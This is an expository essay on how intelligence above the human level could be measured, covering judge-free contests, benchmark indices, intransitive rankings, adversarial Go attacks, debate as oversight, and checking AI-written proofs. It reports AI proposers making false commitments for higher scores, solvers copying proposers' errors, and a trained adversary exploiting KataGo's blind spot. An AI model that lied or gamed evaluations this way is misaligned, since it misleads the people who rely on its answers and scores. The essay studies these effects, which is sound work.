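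Solvers are penalized by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the proposer committed to the first answer and 0 if it committed to the second. A solver that reports 0.9 loses 0.01 in the first case and 0.81 in the second, while a solver that reports 0.5 always loses 0.25. On average, solvers do best by reporting what they believe. The proposer's commitment determines the right answer, so no judge has to decide it.

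Han and colleagues entered 11 models from five companies in a contest with two versions, each made up of ten games of 20 rounds. In each round, every model proposed one question to five solvers. In one version the questions were in ordinary English, such as whether Windsor in Canada is farther south than Detroit. In the other, the proposer wrote a short program and committed to whether its output would be 0 or 1. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions, and GPT-4o-mini came last. Its average penalty was 0.388, so it would have done better by answering 0.5 every time.

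The scores correlated at +0.94 with the average of a set of standard benchmarks, and at between +0.61 and +0.95 with the individual ones. These correlations are quite uncertain, because there were only 11 models and few games. The models also span a wide range of ability, so, as in the mathematics experiment, a high correlation needn't mean that the contest ranks the best ones correctly. Proposers can score well just by separating weak solvers from strong ones. To counter this, Han and colleagues suggest choosing solvers more often if they have done well, so that proposers have to find questions that only some of the best solvers can answer.

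Proposers could also make hard questions by combining easy ones. If a strong solver gives each of twenty independent statements a 99% probability of being true and a weaker one gives each 90%, their answers to any one statement hardly differ. Asked whether all twenty are true, they would report probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.12. Han and colleagues didn't see any model do this, and they think it might be a legitimate way to raise difficulty. However, it would mostly reward reliability, as long tasks do on METR's time horizon.

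### False commitments

The proposer's commitment doesn't have to be true. In the version with programs, anyone can check the commitment by running the program, and 87% of commitments were honest. The false ones earned the proposer 2.4 times as much. Han and colleagues suggest this is because some solvers work out what the program does while others expect a lie, so their reports end up far apart. The winner, GPT-5.5, was also the least honest proposer. It repeatedly used the same kind of question, sometimes with a true commitment and sometimes with a false one.

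Solvers also adapted in a further experiment that let the models reason at length and see who had written each question. One proposer asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". A solver that remembered this answered 0.5 to that proposer's later question, to limit its loss. Another solver used a proposer's past claims to guess what it would claim about the current year, whether or not that claim was true.

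In the earlier example of a faulty answer key, a system that copied the experts' mistakes outscored the perfect solver. SepaRank rewards this kind of copying by design. A solver far above the proposer would do best by predicting the proposer's mistakes and repeating them. That may take a lot of intelligence, but it is a different skill from finding the truth. If the question is a program, the organisers could judge answers by its real output, which would remove the advantage of lying. They couldn't do that for questions whose answers nobody can check, which is where they most need a contest without judges.

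### What a rating depends on

A rating measures whatever the contest rewards. In the version with programs, Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Han and colleagues expected, mainly as a proposer. It seems to have lost points by being helpful. Nearly all its commitments were honest, 92% of its programs contained explanatory comments, and 70% described the calculation as it went along. We can recognise this result as a quirk of the contest because we know Opus 4.8 from other work, but in a mind we didn't understand, we might mistake the same helpfulness for a lack of ability.

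Contestants can also learn to please the judges. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by their wins. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* describes concerns that developers could submit models tuned to the kinds of question that appear there. Such a model would rise in the ranking without getting better at anything else. When people choose the winner by their own opinion, their ability to judge the answers also limits the level of intelligence the contest can measure.

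The same models can rank differently if the mix of voters changes. Suppose two-thirds of the voters are programmers, who prefer model A nine times in ten, and the rest are poets, who prefer model B nine times in ten. A wins 63% of the votes and leads by about 95 points. If two-thirds are poets instead, B leads by about 95 points, although neither model has changed. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single Bradley-Terry score can misrepresent groups of users who want different things. Rankings can also change in contests without voters if strong players beat one another in a circle, because a player's rating then depends on which opponents it met most often.

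Adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction, so the zero is arbitrary. Marro and colleagues set the average strength of the answerers to zero, and Han and colleagues score each model by how far it is above or below the field's average in each round. As on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model's score can therefore change when another model is added or removed. If three models are rated 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400, the best is 200 points above the average. Removing the weakest raises the average to 1,300, so the best is then only 100 points above it.

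Organisers can fix the scale's zero by keeping one unchanging program in the pool and always giving it the same rating. If people have played against that program, its rating also connects the scale to human ability. Eventually the best minds would beat the program every time, and could be compared with it only through a chain of intermediate players. Their measured distance from humans would then depend on every link in that chain, and on the assumption that the odds multiply from one link to the next.

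## Whether minds can be put in a single order

Multiplying odds along a chain of players only works if one kind of strength decides every match. Critics of intelligence scales think minds differ in too many ways for this, so they deny that there is a single scale to extend above the human level. This is a different objection from saying that human examiners are too weak to extend one.

### Against the ladder

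In 1969, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected that psychologists who compared learning in fish, rats, cats and monkeys often treated the animals as rungs on a ladder leading up to humans. Monkeys aren't descended from cats, or cats from rats. Living species are on separate branches of the evolutionary tree, and each has adapted to its own way of life. This removes one reason to expect abilities to rise steadily from fish to monkeys, though they still might.

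The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) extend the criticism to machines in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, but deny that anyone can weigh the goals and environments against one another without being arbitrary. Suppose we divide intellectual work into types of task, weight each type, and combine a system's results into one score, such as 3.56. Another set of weights, about as plausible, would give a very different score.

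Vision takes very complex processing, as engineers discovered when they tried to build machines that could pick out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room. It isn't clear that vision and solving verbal puzzles belong in a single measure of intelligence, but leaving vision out would exclude a large part of what human minds do.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is stranger than either. A strange intelligence may be far better than people in one domain and worse in another. Even within a single domain, it may combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make.

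Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for machines that exceed humans at some things and fall well short at others. She includes today's chatbots, and thinks they would have to become worse at some tasks to match an ordinary person on every task. A defender of the single scale could reply that a savant's strengths and weaknesses might balance out at the human level, just as hikers who take different routes up a mountain all pass the three-quarter mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

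They are right that the weights are a choice. Legg and Hutter's ranking, for example, can reverse on a different reference machine. But a system that is better than another at everything ranks higher under any weights, so how much the argument matters depends on how often two minds are each better at different things.

### Going round in a circle

Suppose three systems take three tests, with these results:

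| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | A | B | C |
| Translating | B | C | A |
| Planning | C | A | B |

Suppose three systems, A, B and C, are tested on proving, planning and translating. A beats B at proving and planning, B beats C at proving and translating, and C beats A at translating and planning. If we rank each pair by which system wins more tests, A is above B, B is above C, and C is above A, so the three can't be put in a single order this way.

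Three sticks can always be ordered by length because "longer than" is transitive. *Intransitive Machines* (2018) distinguishes this relation from "longer more often than", which can run in a circle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. "Better at more tests" can run in a circle in the same way.

Adding up points breaks the circle only if the tests have unequal weights. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, every system gets six. If proving counts for 40% and the other two tests for 30% each, the averages are 2.1 for A, 2.0 for B and 1.9 for C. Moving the extra weight to translating puts B first, and moving it to planning puts C first, so the examiner's choice of weights determines the winner.

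Requiring a bigger majority of tests doesn't do much to prevent circular rankings. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". That is a reasonable way to compare one machine with people, but repeating the comparison across many minds could still produce a cycle, in which each mind beats the next and the last beats the first. Suppose ten systems take ten tests, and the ranking on each new test is the previous ranking with the top system moved to the bottom. Numbering the systems by their rank on the first test, each of the first nine beats the next on nine tests out of ten, and the tenth beats the first on nine.

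One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Ranking by dominance doesn't require weighting the tasks, and it can't produce circular rankings, because if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. But it leaves most pairs unranked. If two systems were equally likely to win each test, one of them would win all of three tests a quarter of the time, all of ten about once in 500, and all of twenty about once in 500,000. Even a system with a 90% chance of winning each test would win all twenty only 12% of the time.

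Dominance could still establish that a mind is above us. If a mind did at least as well as the best person on every task we could score, we wouldn't need to agree on how to weight the tasks. But two minds could both dominate humanity while each was better than the other at something. "Above the human level" might then have a clear meaning even if the minds above that level couldn't be ranked against each other.

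### Scores that rise together

The best evidence for a single order is that AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order around 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

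The Epoch Capabilities Index condenses this agreement into one number per model. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes an index that combines 41 benchmarks, using a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The formula is the one Marro and colleagues used for answerers and problems, with a slope added:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, which has a shallower slope, it needs about 35.

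Because Epoch estimates all these values together, it can compare two models that never took the same test through other models that took both tests. Epoch fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026, Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra listed that model at 167, the highest score so far.

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the index has no maximum, but in practice it has a ceiling because Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. A mind that scored above 0.9 on every benchmark would get no value until somebody wrote harder tests.

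### Why the scores agree

The correlation has several possible explanations, and not all of them would apply to other minds. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things.

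The same article reports a statistical analysis that looks for the combinations of benchmarks that explain the most variation between models. The first combination gives positive weights to the benchmarks and captures about half the variation. The second, which is only borderline significant, separates out models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that best fit this description were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on such tasks, and this didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, which seems about right for one borderline result.

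Time also inflates the correlation. Among schoolchildren aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Epoch acknowledges a similar problem with its own figures. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Rankings might be less consistent across benchmarks that cover only recent models, and people most need a scale to separate close rivals.

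Even a deep correlation among language models might not extend to minds built differently, because the models in the index learn from similar text by similar methods. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field.

Correlations found in one kind of mind can fail in another. Among people, IQ scores go with success at many other things. But in 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a very small computer program that did relatively well on many IQ tests (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013, *On the universality of cognitive tests*), and its scores were not a sign of the wider ability they would suggest in a person. Language models later showed a less extreme mismatch of the same kind. By 2024 some of them scored above the human average on IQ tests, according to Chilson and Schwitzgebel. Yet when the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set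 of interactive puzzles, in March 2026, people could solve every one and the best model scored about 0.5%.

That gap closed quickly, so it wasn't a permanent feature of language models. But it shows that a person and a model with similar results on one test can get very different results on another. Epoch's figures are good evidence that a single number summarises today's language models fairly well. That might remain true of minds far above ours if they descend from these models, but the figures provide very little evidence about minds with a different origin.

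### Fewer circles near the top

Researchers can look for circles directly in games, because every pair of players can play each other. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that circles are common among middling players and rare among very good and very bad ones. A plot with skill as height and the number of circles as width would look like a spinning top. They argue that middling players have many styles that counter one another, while at the highest level the result depends mostly on skill.

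They tested this on nine games, including Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 programs by varying how far ahead a standard search method looked and how it made random choices, and they included some programs that tried to lose. They sorted the programs into clusters. The top cluster holds the programs in a random mixture that no program could beat on average. Removing that cluster and repeating the procedure gives the next one down. A large cluster means that many styles counter one another. The clusters were largest in the middle and shrank towards both ends, as the hypothesis predicts.

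*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) also found the spinning top pattern in games from two online chess sites, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. If all intellectual work followed this pattern, minds above the human level might be easier to rank than people are.

But the programs in the main experiment were mostly variations on the same few search methods, so they had less room for unusual combinations of strengths and weaknesses than minds with different designs would. The Go results also come from a three-by-three board instead of the usual nineteen-by-nineteen one.

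Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ players exists on the full Go board. Each player first places stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number. Both then look up in a table which of them is supposed to win, and the other loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including an enormous circle. They all play Go very badly, so their existence doesn't contradict the claim about the top, but it shows how many circles a game can contain without anyone encountering one.

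Some games don't narrow toward the top. In Blotto, two players secretly divide their soldiers among several battlefields, and whoever sends more soldiers to a battlefield wins it. With six soldiers and three battlefields, the division 3, 2, 1 loses to 1, 3, 2, which loses to 2, 1, 3, which loses to 3, 2, 1, forming a circle like the one in the three tests. Czarnecki and colleagues found that Blotto's clusters keep growing as play improves. They regard Blotto as a game that theorists invented for study, not one that people play for enjoyment. Still, if minds have to divide limited memory or training among many abilities, comparing them may be more like Blotto than chess.

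### The weak player that beats the champion

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, called an adversary, only to beat KataGo. This took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate to be much stronger than the best humans, but human amateurs beat the adversary.

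The adversary doesn't play well. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert at Go, learned the trick from game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an enormous advantage.

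A single rating for each player can't describe these results. A 97.3% score corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, which would put the adversary far above every professional, yet amateurs beat it. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the expectation that results among highly skilled players are mostly transitive.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled ordinary players of many strengths, while Wang and colleagues searched for an exception and trained it against one opponent, KataGo. Without further training, the same adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. In a large pool of opponents, the adversary would get a low rating and KataGo a high one. Both ratings would be sensible averages, but they would not predict the results of games between the two.

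The highest point of the spinning top represents perfect play, not the best human play. A player that never loses can't be part of a circle, in which each player beats the next and the last beats the first. KataGo is far better than people at Go but evidently still far from perfect. A mind could likewise be several levels above ours, if levels exist, and still be in a region where circles are common.

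Removing the weakness has proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. The improved program defended well against the original adversary, but a retrained one beat the version from December 2023 in 65% of games. Another adversary beat the same version in 91% of games with a new trick, though KataGo was searching less deeply.
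- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. A new adversary then beat the final defender in 81% of games, after less than 5% of the defender's training effort.
- They built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was to blame. It fell for the same ring attack.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which people can easily defend against once it has been explained to them. The failures make it unlikely that the first result was a fluke of one version of KataGo. They don't show that every strong system has such a weakness, since Tseng and colleagues think a very different design might remove it.

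Nobody concludes from this that KataGo is bad at Go. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point about image classifiers, which can misidentify a picture after changes that no person would notice. People fall for optical illusions, and we don't treat that as proof that they lack general intelligence. We can recognise KataGo's mistake as a blind spot because amateurs know how to avoid it. If one superhuman mind regularly beat another, we might not know whether it was stronger in general or had found a blind spot. Testing both against a third mind, which needn't be human, would help. If the winner loses to a third mind that the loser beats, then each of the three beats one of the others, and the results don't put them in a single order.

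### Two scores for one model

Even a system's score on a single test depends on how the examiner runs the test. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model during a long session. Both scores came out on the same day, so the model hadn't improved in between.

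Both scores are valid. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models because it comes from the standard harness, which doesn't depend on who made the model. Someone who wants to know what Astra can achieve with good support will care more about 99.9%. But a model that scored 80% with both kinds of harness would rank above Astra on the standard harness and below it on the other.

People's scores depend on conditions too. Most of us can multiply much larger numbers with a pen and paper than without. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe the more serious case of Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. The people around her assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. Her intelligence hadn't changed, but until then no ordinary test could have detected it.

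Dowe and Hernández-Orallo separate the task from the interface through which a subject receives it and responds. A fair interface shouldn't reveal part of the solution or hide part of the problem. They conclude that a test for every kind of mind requires looking for the conditions under which each subject does best. By that rule, Astra's score is 99.9%, provided that its special harness is a fair interface and doesn't help solve the puzzles.

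The rule makes every score provisional, because someone might later find a better interface. This matters most for a mind we don't understand, because we would have little idea which conditions suit it, and a low score might only mean that nobody had found them yet. A level therefore describes a system under stated conditions, such as Astra with a particular harness or KataGo with a particular amount of search. The adversary's success against KataGo fell from 97.3% to 72% when KataGo searched about 2,400 times as much before each move.

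### An order without distances

We would have a reliable order if every test agreed about which of two minds was better, results never ran in a circle (with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A), and everyone accepted the same conditions. But we still wouldn't know how far apart the minds were.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* claims more than an order for the Capabilities Index. It describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. Yet the data don't establish this. Epoch also reports that, when it launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. We can build a second scale on that pattern, with GPT-5 at 1 and a doubling for every five points:

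| Model | Epoch index | Doubling scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 10.6 |

On the index, the step from GPT-5 to Astra is slightly smaller than the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, but on the doubling scale it is about ten times as large.

Benchmark results can't tell us which scale is right. If S is a model's value on the doubling scale and T is a benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, Epoch's formula becomes

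expected score = S^k / (S^k + T^k)

where k depends only on the benchmark's slope. This predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. The distances on the index come from the decision to put capability and difficulty into the formula as a difference instead of a ratio. That is a convenient choice, and it doesn't affect the order. But no test result could show that it measures equal steps of intelligence.

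The same freedom exists above the human level. If we can only rank minds, calling one "six levels above us" means only that five others rank between it and us. A company could then raise its best model by five levels by releasing five weaker versions, without improving the best one.

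## Recognising success one could not have achieved

An examiner can sometimes mark an answer without understanding it, contrary to what sceptics about higher levels assume. The standard example is factoring, which means finding the numbers that multiply to give a larger one. You can factor 8,051 by dividing it by each prime number in turn until you reach the 23rd, which is 83, but to check the answer you only have to multiply 83 by 97.

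The larger a number is, the harder it is to find its factors compared with checking them. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number known as RSA-250, using computing time equivalent to about 2,700 years on one processor core. Each of the two factors has 125 digits, so a patient person could check the result by hand in a few days. C-test ONE also relies on answers being easier to check than to find.

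Checking an answer shows that the solver succeeded, but not how. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so a mind that factored a 600-digit number might have an enormous computer or a method that no human has thought of. Only a new method would suggest higher intelligence.

### Questioning a stronger mind

Many answers are harder to check than a pair of factors, but an examiner can sometimes become confident in them by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind examiner has two pens that look identical to her, and a friend claims that they are different colours. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks whether she swapped them. If the pens were identical, the friend would be guessing, and would get twenty answers in a row right only about once in a million attempts. So she can confirm that her friend sees a difference, though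 she can't see it herself.

Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. IP is the set of problems whose answers a fast examiner can check by questioning a much more powerful prover that she doesn't trust. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, proved that the two sets are the same, a result written IP = PSPACE. These problems include working out which player can force a win in a board game of limited length, even when there are far too many lines of play for anyone to list.

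The theorem requires an exact statement of the problem, and the prover must be unable to predict the examiner's coin tosses. It also allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no real machine has.

Debate uses two machines instead of one. Suppose both carry out the same calculation of thirty trillion steps and report different results. A judge asks each for its result at the halfway point. If these results match, the disagreement arises in the second half, and otherwise it arises in the first. She keeps halving the part in dispute, and after about 45 rounds a single step remains, which she can check herself. If one machine has been right throughout, she now knows which one. Checking every step herself, at one step per second, would have taken nearly a million years.

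Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved a similar result for calculations in which some steps need human judgment. The honest debater has to do only moderately more work than the calculation itself takes, even if its opponent has far more computing power. The number of human judgments the debate requires doesn't grow with the length of the calculation.

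Their theorems assume that the work breaks down into steps a person can judge correctly one at a time. If people's judgments vary at random, the final result also mustn't be too sensitive to small errors in them. A long calculation may meet these conditions, but it is much less clear that a plan for running an economy does.

### How success shows itself

What people can learn from a success depends on what settles it.

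| Kind of task | What settles success | What a success tells us about the mind |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker | It can prove that theorem with the time and computing power it had |
| Contest | The rules of the game | It can beat those opponents under those conditions |
| Physical outcome | Whether the thing works | It can produce that result, unless it was lucky |
| Forecast | Later events | Very little, until there is a long record |
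| Judgment with no later check | Somebody's opinion | It can satisfy that judge |

### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge published his formal proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. He says a printed version would be far too long for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

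A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its public library of mathematics, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had confirmed:

1. The code's statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
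3. The code proves exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it, and two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

Expert readers had less success checking an earlier long proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then led a project to check the proof by computer, which took until 2014.

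Proof checkers can have bugs too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bogus proof, a few lines long, that Lean appeared to accept. Lean can evaluate an expression from its logical definition or by running compiled code. For a one-byte piece of a text at an extremely distant position, the first method returned nothing and the second returned the whole text. The bogus proof combined the two results into a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The kernel, the small core of Lean that checks each step, was not at fault. An examiner who looked at the list of the proof's assumptions would have been warned by an extra one about the compiler.

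Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis together, so the proof doesn't show what either could have done alone. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

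The problem may also be within human reach. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft of a different proof, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still working through it. If it is correct, a person has solved the problem too, and Alpöge's proof can't by itself show that Claude is more capable than every human.

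### What the code proves

Even with Lean, people still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they wanted.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, in a paper and in Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the success is probably real, but anyone who studied the paper to learn how the model achieved it would have been studying a different argument from the one in the Lean code.

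A correct proof may also prove an easier theorem than people think. In October OpenAI said it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, and called this part of another famous prize problem. Woit (2026), in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the official description of the problem specifically excludes such a weak existence proof without further results, which OpenAI hasn't supplied. If he is right, the proof could be flawless and still show much less ability than a solution to the prize problem would. The Riemann proof avoids this difficulty because Alpöge didn't write the statement he proved.

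Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate a model because they don't recognise all that its answer achieves. For example, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, New Scientist reported in December that outside researchers had noticed that an OpenAI proof about circuit complexity solved a harder problem than the one the model had been given.

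### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of mathematical results. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs and many didn't, so the release lets readers compare success that a machine can confirm with success that people have to judge.

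OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument and affected the other two. The company revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

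By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some contain possibly serious errors. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

Experts have struggled to judge the manuscripts by reading them. The mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A theorem can be true even if it is badly explained, so readers who go by the quality of the writing might throw away real successes.

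One of the most prominent results is a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood it. In late November the proof was still unchecked. Kim can use the result if it is true, but he can't yet tell whether it is a success or how much ability it took to find.

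At least one claim has received unexpected support from a separate proof. A manuscript states that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, every relevant zero has real part exactly 1/2, so Alpöge's proof of it implies the manuscript's claim. We can therefore accept the claim without having checked the manuscript's own argument, which might still be wrong.

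IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. That would help anyone estimate the model's level, because a list of successes doesn't show which problems the model can't solve. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model chose some of the problems itself, because the questions are so specific. If it did, those problems may be ones that happened to suit it.

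### Tests made of open problems

An unsolved problem has no answer key that an examiner could get wrong or a model could memorise. Epoch AI tests models on open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

The examiner has to know that the problem is really open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. Finding them was useful, but it is evidence of skill at searching the literature. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that other people had also already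 obtained some of the results in the 722 manuscripts.

Comparing an AI with people on open problems also introduces a selection effect that puts people at a disadvantage, because these are problems people have so far failed to solve. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking is Broken* that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. This put those five at a similar disadvantage against any new model.

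Suppose human mathematicians and a machine can each solve half of a set of 100 problems, and that whether one can solve a problem is unrelated to whether the other can. The mathematicians work first and publish solutions to 50, then the machine solves 25 of the 50 that are still open. The machine has solved 25 of the open problems and the mathematicians none, although the two are equally good over the full set. A machine that solves many open problems can therefore do things people haven't done, but it may be no better than people overall.

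How much a solution shows about the solver's ability also depends on how hard people have already tried to solve the problem. Generations of mathematicians have worked on the Riemann Hypothesis, while a minor question may have stayed open because hardly anyone attempted it.

### Mistakes in the answer keys

Open problems look better than tests with an answer key, because the key can be wrong even when experts write the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. Professional mathematicians had written the problems.

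Programming tests have similar defects. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real software faults and marks each fix by running automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, so a perfect programmer could be marked wrong on up to 16% of the benchmark. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, also has defects.

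The audit also found that leading models' training data included some of the problems. A model that has memorised the original programmer's fix can pass a test that rejects equally good alternatives. Such a model could outscore a better programmer, just as the system that copied the experts' mistakes could outscore a better one in the earlier example of a faulty key.

OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts and revised 14, which together make up 2.4% of the total. That is far below 42%, but it counts only the mistakes that came to light almost immediately, and many manuscripts had no complete check, so the true error rate could be much higher.

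### Experiments and forecasts

Outside mathematics, people can often recognise success by its effects. If a machine designs a drug and a large trial finds that it halves the death rate from a disease, the main explanation other than skill is luck. If one compound in 200 works and a thousand machines each pick one at random, about five of them will appear skilled. Asking the same machine for more drugs helps distinguish skill from luck, because a machine picking at random would succeed three times in a row only about once in eight million attempts.

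Judging forecasters takes a much longer record, because even a good forecaster is often wrong. Suppose one forecaster is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and another about 75%. An examiner would need roughly 560 unrelated questions for that difference to exceed twice its standard error, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously. She would also have to wait until the outcomes were known, which could take fifty years for long-range questions.

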